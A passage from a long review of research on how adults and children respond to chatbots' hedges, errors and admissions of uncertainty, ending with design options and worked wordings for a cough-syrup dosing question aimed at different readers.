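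Biswas and Lin found that users questioned hedged replies slightly more often. After adjusting for topic, length, model and other features, hedging was associated with a 10% higher ratio of checking to accepting and a 4% higher ratio of challenging to accepting. If users checked 20 unhedged replies for every 100 they accepted, they would check 22 hedged replies for every 100 they accepted. When people asked for technical help, hedging was associated with slightly more checking but less challenging.

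Such small differences suggest that most hedges pass without comment. Hedges may not account for all of the difference, because people may ask harder questions in the conversations where chatbots hedge. The records also don't show whether the answers were wrong, so it's unclear whether the extra checking was warranted. They leave out web searches and conversations with a parent or doctor, the checks that would help most. Asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?" is a weaker check because the user still relies on the system that gave the doubtful answer.

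The topic, the type of request and how far the conversation had gone predicted users' reactions slightly better than the features of the reply did, but neither set of factors predicted them well. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users questioned at least 70% of the claims they responded to. The 29% average therefore combines some users who questioned most claims with many who questioned very few.

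### The adults missing from the results

None of the main experiments here gives separate results by numeracy, education or age. This is a serious gap, because people who have trouble with percentages or long texts may respond to hedges quite differently from the average participant.

The closest result is about subject knowledge, which Steyvers and colleagues measured by asking people how well they would do on similar exam questions. Those who expected to get more than half right were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who expected to do worse (discrimination scores of 0.60 and 0.58). But someone can know a lot of history and still be bad with numbers, and people may misjudge their own knowledge.

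Some studies also screened out people who might struggle. Kim and colleagues recruited crowd workers with at least 2,000 completed tasks and an approval rating of at least 99%, because pilot studies with looser requirements had produced poor data. Poelitz and colleagues required fluent English and excluded people who reported language-related, visual or cognitive impairments. Rathi and colleagues required advanced skill in both languages. These criteria are reasonable ways to get clean data, but they favour careful readers, so the average user may well get less from a hedge than these participants did.

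Warren and colleagues recruited a more representative sample, meant to match American adults in age, sex, race and education, although it excluded people who rarely used AI. They didn't report whether the 0.15-point effect of confidence indicators was larger for graduates than for people who had left school early. Their data from more than 5,000 participants could probably give at least a rough answer.

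## How do children respond to errors and uncertainty from machines?

Nearly all the research on how children use hedges involves people or puppets. A child might treat a chatbot much as she treats a person, or she might think of it as a kind of calculator, which either works or is broken and never expresses doubt. Experiments with computers, voice assistants and robots show that children lose trust in devices that make mistakes, as they do with people. Far fewer studies have looked at how children respond when a device expresses uncertainty.

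### Devices that make mistakes

In a 2013 experiment by Danovitch and Alzahabi, children aged three to five saw one computer give accurate answers and another give inaccurate ones. They then relied on the accurate computer for the names of new objects and for unfamiliar facts. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite later studies that extended the finding to the internet and to humanoid robots.

Li and Yow ran a similar test in Singapore with children of the same age. Each child heard either a human or a robot name familiar things, such as a ball or a book, and then something new. The familiar things were named correctly for some children and wrongly for others. Children mostly accepted new names from a speaker who had been right before. According to Neuroscience News' *Kids' Trust in Robots vs Humans*, younger children were more willing to believe an inaccurate human than an inaccurate robot,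 while older children distrusted both. The study split the two groups at the median age, about four and a half (*Who do children trust more, robots or humans?*).

*Living in a digital ecology* reports a similar result for 180 Chinese preschoolers, who were about four years old on average. Accuracy affected how much they trusted a voice assistant or a robot, but they trusted a human even when the human had been wrong. Young children may therefore be stricter with devices than with adults, perhaps because they have many other reasons to trust adults.

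Children respond differently when they have to side with a robot against a person. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (Baumann, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a robot named familiar objects correctly while a human named them wrongly, and three-year-olds then trusted the two equally. *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026) used informants that didn't speak. Three-year-olds again hesitated to side with an accurate robot over an inaccurate human, but five-year-olds sided with the robot.

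Most devices that children use are often right but sometimes make mistakes. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) tested how quickly children adjust when this happens. In the study, 168 American children aged four to seven played a guessing game over a video call. In each of eight rounds, the child saw a strange object and three possible names for it. A partner, either a young woman or a small humanoid robot, suggested one of the names. The child then chose a name and immediately learned whether it was right. The partner's first four suggestions were right and the last four were wrong.

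| The partner's record so far | Children who followed the next suggestion |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 61% |
| Four right, one wrong | 57–68% |
| Four right, two wrong | 25–43% |
| Four right, three wrong | 18–25% |

The ranges cover different versions of the game. A child who guessed would pick the suggested name a third of the time. One mistake made little difference, but after two, most children stopped following the partner's suggestions. Overall, the children trusted the robot about as much as the woman. *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020) likewise found no substantial overall difference in trust when children played in person with a human or a robot.

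The versions differed in what the partner said after each mistake. Some partners admitted it ("oops I made a mistake"), some also apologised, and some gloated ("ha ha I told you the wrong one"). After two wrong answers, only 7% of children followed the gloating woman's suggestions (the table leaves her out of its last two rows). The older children were warier than the younger ones and adults, but they were more willing to keep following a robot that apologised than a woman who did. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that they saw the woman's apology as ordinary manners and the robot's as real remorse.

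The apology didn't help these children, because every suggestion after it was wrong. It maintained their trust but gave them no information about the next answer. A chatbot that apologises charmingly for its errors could have the same effect.

The partner also introduced its suggestions with "I think", as in "I think it is a lorp", whether they were right or wrong. Because the hedge never varied, the children could judge the partner only by its results. They adjusted well, but they learned the truth after every guess, which chatbot users rarely do.

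### Asking a device and believing it

Children start to prefer devices as sources of information at around five. In *Children's Trust in Technological and Human Informants*, four-year-olds preferred to ask a human, while five-year-olds increasingly preferred the technology. But a child who prefers to ask a device doesn't necessarily believe it more than a person. Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) asked 30 children aged five and six whether they wanted to learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, or from a person. The children preferred to ask the Echo, but when the two contradicted each other, they trusted neither more than the other.

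Children's trust in a device also depends on what they are asking about. *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022) compared children's trust in an unfamiliar voice assistant with their trust in a human. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard and Danovitch, 2021), a conference summary, reports that children aged four and five trusted the assistant for personal information about the researcher, which a device is unlikely to have. Those aged seven and eight trusted it for information about science and culture. The older children seem to have had a better idea of what the device might know, but not of when it might be wrong.

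Older children also use sources that they trust less. Goldstein, Gattei and Calero (2026), in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants*, asked 123 fourth- and fifth-graders how they would learn about earthquakes and about "blickets", a made-up word. In 74% of answers, they chose a website, a book or another non-human source over a person. Yet they rated people as more trustworthy and expected to enjoy learning from them more. They chose people more often for blickets (33%), which they knew nothing about, than for earthquakes (20%).

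Children overwhelmingly want a doctor to answer questions about their own health. In *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots*, an undated student presentation, Murugavel and Girouard had 125 children aged 7 to 14 choose between pairs of sources for such questions.

| Choice offered | Preferred source | Share who preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor or chatbot | Doctor | 98% |
| Doctor or grown-up | Doctor | 96% |
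| Grown-up or chatbot | Grown-up | 60% |

The last row is the most relevant to the girl with the cough, since children seldom have a doctor at home to ask. Four in ten children would rather have asked the chatbot than a grown-up. The choice was hypothetical, and they might have answered differently about their own mother than about "a grownup". Still, children who went to the chatbot because they preferred it may be somewhat reluctant to follow a hedge that sends them to an adult.

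### Why wrong answers look right

Children can trust a device less because of a mistake only if they recognise the mistake, and in an early study of ChatGPT they often didn't. Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, showed 26 American middle-school girls screenshots of five answers, three of which were wrong. The girls marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. They marked the wrong answers as correct 59% of the time.

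The figure was 73% for instructions on adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs, which one girl believed because "it labels out the steps". Others were impressed by dates, or by ChatGPT showing its working on a long multiplication. But in one of the two groups, some girls noticed something odd in the working and did the sum themselves, and others copied them. Only 36% of that group accepted the wrong product, compared with 67% of the other group.

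This study is largely out of date because its participants saw still images from an early chatbot, and today's systems are much less likely to fail at multiplication. But they still set out their answers, including the wrong ones, in neat numbered steps. Steyvers and colleagues found that long explanations make adults more confident without helping them spot errors, so the girls' mistake was not specific to children. After seeing the correct answers, the girls went from trusting ChatGPT too much to being disillusioned with it, and disillusionment is no better a guide to which answers are right.

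Some children test for themselves whether a chatbot is reliable. In *Ask Me Anything*, Vahedian Movahed and Martin (2025) let 63 pupils, from first-graders to eighth-graders, question a chatbot about dinosaurs, shoes or astronomy. Several asked questions they already knew the answers to. One seventh-grader asked how big a T. rex was and which dinosaur could fly, and when the replies were right, she concluded that she could rely on the chatbot.

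It is sensible for a child to test a chatbot with questions she can already answer, but those tend to be easy for a chatbot. One that answers every question about famous dinosaurs correctly may still give the wrong dose of cough syrup. A hedge would be most useful on questions the child can't check herself.

A robot can talk even older pupils out of a right answer they have already worked out. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 secondary-school students worked on a geometry problem with a robot. After all the students had produced evidence for the correct solution, the robot proposed a wrong one and argued for it. Three students agreed at once, eleven gave in after a debate and eight held out.

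The robot argued in a neutral tone and showed no sign of doubt. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that this may have made its arguments seem more objective, and that a robot that signalled uncertainty about unreliable information might help students keep to their own views. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test. The study also did not include a human partner, who might have persuaded just as many students.

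### When a device says "I don't know"

Girouard-Hallam and colleagues ran the closest test of how children judge a device that admits ignorance, an experiment with smart speakers. They adapted an earlier test in which one person gave an exact number for the leaves in the world and another said nobody could know. The participants were 124 American children aged 5 to 12 and 115 of their parents.

In each of twelve trials, two speakers answered the same question. One gave an exact answer, and the other said "I do not know" and that a precise answer was impossible. The participants then picked the better speaker. Eight questions had no knowable answer. Four of these were about huge numbers, such as how many blades of grass sprouted in New York state last year (the exact speaker said 537,454,265,729,986,534). The other four were about the future, such as the most popular boys' name three years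 from now (the exact speaker said "definitely" Blaise). The remaining four had answers that a speaker could find or reasonably estimate, such as the number of keys on a piano.

| Type of question | When children preferred "I do not know" |
| --- | --- |
| Unknowable future | Most of the time from about age 8 |
| Unknowable number | Consistently from about age 10 |
| Answerable question | Less than a quarter of the time overall |

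The older children preferred "I do not know" from a device when it was the right reply and rejected it when it wasn't. Children began making this distinction with devices at roughly the same age as with human speakers.

Compared with the children in the earlier study of people, however, these children accepted ignorance about the future at a younger age and ignorance about numbers at an older one. Girouard-Hallam and colleagues suggest that children expect technology to be as bad as people at predicting the future but to know nearly every fact, which might include exact numbers. Children familiar with voice assistants were *more* inclined to accept the impossible answers, especially at older ages. Using a device evidently doesn't by itself teach children its limits, perhaps because the device does so well on homework sums.

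The girl with the cough is asking for a number that is printed on the syrup bottle. If she thinks devices know such facts, "I don't know" may seem like a fault in the device rather than a warning. Young children often get frustrated by such replies and rephrase the question to get an answer, according to earlier work that Girouard-Hallam and colleagues cite. Older children are more willing to move on. Rephrasing is risky with a chatbot because the second version of a question may well get a plain answer that is no more reliable than the first.

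Children can also lose trust in a device that says "I don't know" when they have good reason to expect an answer. MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa* describes research in which children asked voice assistants about unicorns and other fantasy creatures. The assistants often have instructions to say "I don't know" about such things, presumably to avoid spoiling children's belief in Santa Claus, and that answer made them seem less trustworthy.

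The smart-speaker experiment is limited evidence about hedging. The speaker that gave no precise answer said that nobody could, which is more about the question than about the speaker's own knowledge. The children also judged which speaker was better, and never had to accept or reject an answer that might be wrong. The families were well off, and more than half of the parents held a graduate or professional degree.

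### How sure should a chatbot sound?

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had children build their own chatbots rather than judge one. In three workshops, 115 learners made 119 chatbots by writing rules and setting sliders for traits such as confidence and transparency.

The confidence slider had three positions. At 1, the chatbot hedged with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…". At 2, the default, it suggested an answer and told the user to check it. At 3, it stated the answer without hedging. The slider changed only how confident the chatbot sounded. A separate bar showed how confident the underlying model was, so pupils could notice when the chatbot's tone didn't match the model's confidence. The transparency slider controlled how openly the chatbot discussed its limits and sources.

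| | Elementary school | Middle school | High school |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ages | 7–9 | 10–13 | 14–18 |
| Pupils | 76 | 24 | 15 |
| Chatbots compared | 44 | 58 | 17 |
| Average confidence setting | 2.68 | 2.62 | 2.29 |
| Average transparency setting | 2.18 | 2.28 | 2.59 |
| Workshop | Three weeks at a summer school | Two-day camp | Six weeks online |

Both younger groups set the chatbot's confidence significantly higher than the high-school pupils did, and no elementary pupil chose the setting with the phrase "I'm not sure, but…". No high-school pupil chose the lowest level of transparency. This may be because younger children take sounding sure as a sign of trustworthiness, as they tend to with people, while older ones care more about whether a chatbot states its limits.

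Many pupils set confidence high even though they had good reason to know that a confident chatbot can be wrong. The workshops taught them that AI can make false statements, and when a pupil's instructions were vague, the software secretly rewrote some replies to make them fluent but wrong.

Of the 34 chatbots that middle-school pupils built for fun, five had instructions to give wrong answers and five to talk nonsense. As a joke, one pupil turned confidence "way up" on a chatbot of this kind, so that it would seem sure even when it was wrong. The same pupil set confidence to medium on a chatbot for schoolwork, so that it would accept corrections. This pupil understood that confidence and accuracy can differ.

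Even for chatbots for schoolwork alone, middle-school pupils chose higher confidence than high-school pupils (2.69 against 2.13), so jokes don't explain the whole age difference.

Another middle-school pupil had built one honest chatbot and one that gave wrong answers, and called both "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do". This is right in a sense, but the pupil knew that the second chatbot's answers were wrong, and a classmate who asked it a question might not. The remark also points to a problem with surveys, because a child who says that she trusts a chatbot may mean that it works as expected, not that its answers are true.

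Children also used other standards. A teacher reported that one elementary pupil couldn't trust a chatbot based on a character from a class story because the character had eaten everyone's picnic. High-school pupils more often said that a chatbot's confidence should match its accuracy. One found that a chatbot set to high confidence and high assertiveness was "stubborn" and wouldn't accept corrections, and that medium settings fixed this.

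Middle- and high-school pupils put more effort into written rules than into the sliders. One told a chatbot always to double-check its information, and felt that this had helped a lot because the words "double check" then appeared in its displayed reasoning. The rule may have improved the answers, but the appearance of those words is weak evidence that the chatbot checked anything. The girls who trusted ChatGPT's multiplication because it showed its working made a similar inference.

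The age comparison can't show that growing up changes how children set the slider, as Ozturk and colleagues acknowledge. The three groups also differed in their lessons, schedules and software. The elementary pupils used a version that turned a photo of a toy into a talking character, and a child may want a toy to sound bold for reasons unrelated to trust. Nobody interviewed these pupils about trustworthiness, so the explanation for their settings is partly guesswork. The high-school group was very small, and the 24 middle-school pupils made 58 chatbots between them, so those settings aren't independent.

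The study also measured how children wanted their own chatbots to sound. A child may prefer to build a confident chatbot and still notice when another chatbot hedges. But if developers followed these preferences, a chatbot for seven-year-olds would hardly ever say "I'm not sure".

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied how much an AI system hedges and measured how often children accept its right and wrong answers. Ozturk and colleagues mention a similar study by Li and others, in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. But their summary doesn't include the learners' ages or whether they also adopted fewer right answers.

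The research closest to such a test with children involves robots that hesitate. In *Does your robot know?*, Beelen, Velner and colleagues (2021) proposed a robot that would help children aged 10 to 12 search for information. If a child's speech showed signs of too much trust, the robot would express uncertainty to make the child more critical. They called it an open question which behaviour would lower a child's trust.

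In their first experiment, described in *Designing Conversational Robots with Children during the Pandemic*, Beelen, Velner and colleagues (2022) had 30 children play a quiz over a video call with two robots, one designed to seem trustworthy and the other untrustworthy. The children trusted both highly. In an earlier pilot, the untrustworthy robot had a neutral face and a monotonous voice, and gave wrong answers. One child said they didn't trust it, but added that "if the robot says so, it must be true".

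The proposal also has a drawback as a way of calibrating trust. If a robot hedges whenever a child seems too trusting, its hedges don't depend on how likely its answers are to be wrong. The child might become more careful in general, but the hedges wouldn't help her work out which answers to doubt.

Several conclusions about children and chatbots rest on analogy because no study has tested them directly. Studies have tested which hedges children can rank and when children give credit for justified hesitation, but they used people and puppets, not chatbots. The evidence that a hedge can make listeners reject correct answers comes from adults.

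The analogy between people and devices is strongest for errors, because many experiments have tested it directly and children of about five treat inaccurate people and inaccurate devices much alike. It is weaker for uncertainty, because children expect devices to know facts and numbers that they would excuse a person for not knowing. They might therefore take a chatbot's hedge more seriously than a person's, as a sign that something is badly wrong, or they might ignore it because they assume the computer knows the answer. Existing studies don't clearly support either prediction, and the two call for opposite designs.

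## What would help a listener who cannot use a hedge?

The girl with the cough has to interpret "I'm not sure, but" and work out what to do about it before the phrase can help her. Designers can do some of that work for her. A chatbot could decline to answer, point to the doubtful part of its answer or name somebody to ask, and a school could give her practice at spotting mistakes. Each option requires her to do something different, and researchers have tried most of them only on adults.

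### Standing warnings

A reader only has to notice and remember a warning such as "AI can make mistakes". It doesn't identify which answers are wrong, but it can still change what people do. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, ran a classroom experiment with 252 school students. They used two versions of a maths tutoring program that behaved identically, except that one displayed a warning that it might make mistakes. Students who saw the warning asked for significantly more hints.

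It is hard to say whether this was a good result. A student who asks for a hint may be reconsidering, but the hint comes from the same program the warning was about.

A chatbot that hedges every reply also gives a standing warning. Li, Song and colleagues (*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, 2026) tested one with people learning science and maths. The learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the warning more credible and keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

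Warnings usually tell people to check, which many can't do well. Li, Song and colleagues programmed a statistics chatbot to make specific mistakes (*Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, 2025). The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, could use an online textbook and search engines, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems with a button. They had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025). Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for those who didn't.

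Some learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed, which is a poor strategy for a beginner. People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language wasn't English reported fewer of the errors.

A warning may work better when readers can find the mistake by reasoning. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 American adults answer questions, see advice from GPT-4o and then answer again. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. On reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, the reminder helped people follow right advice more and wrong advice less, though it didn't make their final answers significantly more accurate. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar from a photo, the reminder didn't make them better at choosing which advice to follow.

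This is likely because thinking again can help a reader find the flaw in an argument but not count hidden beans. For a child who can't make sense of the label, the syrup question is more like the beans. Bo and colleagues also expect people to eventually ignore a constant notice, and they suggest showing it only where errors are especially common, though it would then no longer be a standing warning.

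### Declining to answer

A listener can understand "I don't know" without understanding probability. A system that says this withholds its doubtful answer, so the listener doesn't have to decide whether to reject it. If the chatbot in the invented example declined to answer whenever it would have hedged, a listener who ignores hedges would avoid 15 mistakes but lose 15 right answers.

When a chatbot declines to answer questions it is unsure about, it protects people who miss hedges from its mistakes. But a listener who checks every hedged answer would have caught those mistakes anyway, so she gains nothing and loses the answers that would have been right.

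When a device declines to answer, the listener also needs another source to ask. Otherwise, a child may rephrase the question until she gets an answer, or decide that the device is broken, since children expect devices to know facts. Many chatbots have rarely declined. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its replies and never declined to answer. Some newer models decline far more often.

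Bo and colleagues tested advice in which GPT-4o gave its reasoning but left out the final answer. On the LSAT questions, people were better at sticking to their own answer when the advice was wrong. But the overall balance between accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice did not clearly improve, and people took significantly longer. This approach could suit homework, where working out the answer is the point. It would be a bad way to tell a child a medicine dose, because she might calculate it wrongly.

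### Marking the doubtful part

Highlighting narrows the search for a mistake, but the reader has to know what the colour means and be able to check the marked words. In another condition, Bo and colleagues marked words in strong red if GPT-4o had given them a probability below about 37%, and in pink if the probability was between about 37% and 61%. People resisted more of the wrong LSAT advice, but again the overall balance didn't clearly improve. Of the three designs, highlighting had the least effect on reliance.

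One problem is that a low-probability word doesn't necessarily indicate a doubtful fact. A model may split its probability between "big" and "large" while assigning a high probability to the claim itself. Another is that one sentence may contain several doubtful facts, or the doubt may be about how two facts fit together.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks whole claims and the relations between them, ranks them by how much they need checking, and explains each one. They tested it on 18 regular AI users aged 18 to 26. Each person could make up to five checks on a long AI-written text before handing it to an imaginary teammate. They compared the system with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high.

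| | Simple labels | U-Lens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks spent on claims with no error (of five) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Judgements about checked claims that were right | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The differences in wasted checks and time were statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy was not. With only 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy.

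Marking some sentences can also lead readers to assume that the rest are safe. One participant said that if an error was in an unmarked sentence, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Another admitted to reading the unmarked text less carefully. The absence of a hedge can reassure people in the same way, and the danger is greater for readers who have no knowledge of their own to check the text against.

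### Telling the listener what to do

The system can weigh the doubt against the stakes and give the listener an instruction that contains no probability, such as "Ask a pharmacist before taking this." She has to understand the instruction, which is much easier than understanding a hedge, and be able to carry it out.

The evidence for this approach is thin. U-Lens recommended an action for each marked claim, such as a web search for a simple fact, and participants chose the main recommendation in 43 of 90 checks. Ten of the 18 participants said the system helped them decide what to ask a model or what to look for on a web page. But the participants were students with several tools at hand, and the recommendations came with rankings and explanations, so the study can't isolate the effect of the advice. Nobody appears to have tested whether children ask a grown-up when a chatbot tells them to.

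If every answer about medicine includes advice like this, the advice carries no more information than a standing warning, and readers may reasonably take it for legal cover. It also fails when the pharmacy is shut or the girl is home alone. The action should therefore use something within her reach, such as the bottle or a phone, and include a fallback. Waiting is a good fallback for a cough but could be disastrous for a severe allergic reaction, so designers can't use the same fallback for every question.

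### Sources and contradictions

Links let readers check an answer without judging how sure the system is. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested links on 308 American adults with a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The questions came from two *National Geographic Kids* books of strange facts, but most adults in a pilot study got them wrong.

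| What Theta's reply contained | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only an answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions whose right answers sound wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Few designs do both, but people still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

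Most people (189 of 308) didn't click on any links. When Theta was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked a link and 24% of the time if they saw links but didn't click. Careful people may click more, so the links may not explain the whole difference. Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources could make a bad answer look more trustworthy.

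The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and the readers were adults who could understand them. A seven-year-old would get little help from a link to a medical website, and a parent with weak reading skills may also struggle with it.

Readers can sometimes spot a wrong answer because its explanation contradicts itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradicting explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Noticing the contradiction about Brazil takes some arithmetic, so it would be least useful to the people who most need this design. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find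 contradictions and highlight them.

Shorter replies might help too. In a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, learners were better at detecting logical errors when the chatbot was less wordy, though they didn't consult other resources more often.

### Explaining the doubt

"I don't know which syrup you have" is more useful than "I'm not sure" because the listener can tell what information is missing. U-Lens gave reasons like this, such as that a text might have confused two places. Seventeen of the 18 participants said the explanations helped them see what was uncertain, and nine said they became more suspicious or changed their minds about what to suspect. But eight found that the explanations had too much information or were repetitive, even though these participants read for work or a degree.

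A more serious problem is that the explanation may be untrue. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis partly about explaining uncertainty in automated fact-checking, distinguishes explanations that people find plausible from those that reflect how the model reached its output. An explanation that is plausible but doesn't reflect how the model reached its output can give users unjustified confidence. For example, a chatbot might give a sensible reason for its uncertainty that has nothing to do with why its answers vary.

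When a chatbot explains why it is unsure, reasons about the question are safer than reasons about the model, because the listener can check them. A girl who asks about a syrup can check whether she named it. Instead of explaining its doubt, the chatbot could also ask "What is the name on the bottle?", which many nine-year-olds can answer. Asking wouldn't help if the chatbot then gave a confident wrong answer about the right syrup.

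### Practice with answers that can be checked

People could also learn how far to trust a system if they saw, right after each answer, whether it was correct. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *When AI Gets It Wrong and What Children Can Learn From It* describes AI Puzzlers, a game for practising this. Children aged 6 to 12 worked out the hidden rule that changes one coloured grid into another, then watched an AI system try. They expected it to succeed and were astonished when it failed. When they asked the system to explain its reasoning, the explanation often didn't match its solution.

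The game works because children can judge the answer themselves. But the evidence comes from observations, not a controlled experiment, and doesn't show that the children later doubted an AI's answer about anything else. The puzzles are also becoming less useful because newer AI systems do much better on them. A teacher might need a weaker model or another task to show children a mistake.

How much practice would someone need to learn what a chatbot's hedges mean? In the invented example, 50% of hedged answers and 10% of plain ones were wrong. The table gives the chance that a user who finds out the truth about equal numbers of hedged and plain answers sees more errors among the hedged ones.

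| Answers checked | Chatbot in the example | Chatbot with weak hedges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 hedged and 2 plain | 65% | |
| 5 hedged and 5 plain | 88% | |
| 10 hedged and 10 plain | 97% | 59% |

The last column is for a chatbot whose hedges are about as informative as those of the open models that scored 0.56 for discrimination. If 22% of its answers are wrong, the error rate is about 27% for hedged answers and 18% for plain ones. After 20 checked answers, its user has little more than an even chance of seeing that hedged answers are wrong more often, and practice can't make the hedges more informative.

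What people learn with a system may also fade without it. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) compared three ways of correcting false claims, in three countries. A chatbot produced the largest immediate gains in telling true claims from false ones. When people tried again a week later without help, the chatbot's gains had declined relative to those from the simpler methods in two of the countries. In India, the decline was about as large for claims that the chatbot had never discussed. These people weren't learning to spot a chatbot's own errors, but the result is a reason not to judge any training by its immediate effects alone.

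### Should a chatbot hedge like a person?

Ulmer and colleagues propose "anthropomimetic uncertainty", in which AI systems imitate the way people express uncertainty. A system would use the same expressions for similar levels of doubt, adapt them to the listener and the problem, and explain the reasons for its doubt. They argue that numbers alone are not enough, because numbers can look more precise than they are and people with low numeracy may misread them.

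Current chatbots express uncertainty inconsistently. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to several commercial models while changing the imagined relationship between speaker and listener. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. When a model played a citizen answering a monarch, it almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both forms. How well the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy also varied widely, even though the questions were the same. Telling a chatbot that its user is seven could therefore change how much it hedges without making its answers any more or less accurate, so a children's version would need its own calibration test.

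One objection is that a chatbot that hedges like a person invites people to treat it as one. Ulmer and colleagues say they don't want to encourage this, but they think people will inevitably treat a conversational system as somewhat human, and that familiar ways of expressing doubt would reduce the resulting risks. This argument is fairly persuasive when the users are adults, because they already interpret a chatbot's words by human conventions.

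But those conventions include politeness, so listeners may also find it easier to dismiss a more human "I'm not sure" as good manners. The proposal is also harder to apply to young children, who first recognise doubt from shrugs, frowns and hesitant voices. Imitating these would mean giving the chatbot a face or a faltering voice. A child might then notice more easily when the chatbot is unsure, but she might also come to see it as a friend and trust it to stop her from taking too much medicine.

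Designers could have a program express doubt consistently without making it sound like a person, for example with "This program doesn't know." This wording may have less effect, since first-person hedges affected adults more than impersonal ones in the medical experiment with the fictional search engine.

UNICEF's current advice is compatible with that compromise. Version 3.0 of its *Guidance on AI and children*, from 2025, sets out ten requirements, one of which is to provide transparency, explainability and accountability for children. None of the ten headings mentions uncertainty. UNICEF's *Child Centric AI* more specifically asks that a system make clear when a child is dealing with AI and explain what the system is doing in age-appropriate language "at the moment it matters". If the system were unsure about the syrup, this would mean putting a warning in the answer itself, in words the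 child knows, and not on a help page.

### One medicine question, three readers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether they can have another spoonful of cough syrup two hours after the last one. The chatbot's likeliest answer is yes, and its record shows that 60% of its answers like this one are right. Let *H* be the harm from taking the syrup if that answer is wrong, and *W* the cost of coughing for a while longer. Taking the spoonful has an expected cost of 0.4 × *H*, so it is the better choice only if

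0.4 × *H* < *W*, or *H* < 2.5 × *W*

Taking too much medicine could easily be more than two and a half times as bad as waiting longer, so all three readers should check before taking any, and only the wording of that advice needs to differ between them.

- **For a seven-year-old, read aloud as well as shown:** "Don't take any more syrup now. Too much can make children sick. This computer doesn't know if more is safe for you. Show the bottle to a grown-up."
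- **For an adult with low numeracy:** "Don't take another spoonful yet. Look on the label for how long to wait, or ask a pharmacist. This computer often gets questions like this wrong: 4 out of every 10." A row of ten shapes, four of them shaded, appears underneath.
- **For a confident reader:** "Check the label before taking another spoonful. The likeliest answer is that two hours is long enough, but 40% of answers like this one are wrong. The doubtful part is the waiting time, which differs between syrups, and you haven't named yours." A link leads to advice on cough syrups.

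Few of these choices have direct evidence behind them.

| Choice | Reader | Tested or inferred? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put the action first | All three | Inferred |
| Name an object or person to consult | All three | Inferred. Young adults followed recommended checks about half the time |
| "Doesn't know" instead of "I think" | Child | Tested with people and smart speakers, with mixed results |
| Describe what the syrup can do | Child | Inferred from 5-year-olds learning about a music machine |
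| Leave out the likeliest answer | Child, low numeracy | Inferred |
| A count out of ten, with a picture | Low numeracy | Inferred from harder problems, mostly with more numerate people |
| A percentage of "answers like this one" | Confident reader | Inferred. Percentages helped people make decisions about the weather |
| Name the doubtful part and the reason | Confident reader | Tested on 18 young adults, with fewer wasted checks but no clear gain in accuracy |
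| Give a link | Confident reader | Tested on 308 adults with trivia questions |

The first two versions make people wait needlessly in six cases out of ten. This is a minor problem for a cough, but it would be a serious one where delay does harm.

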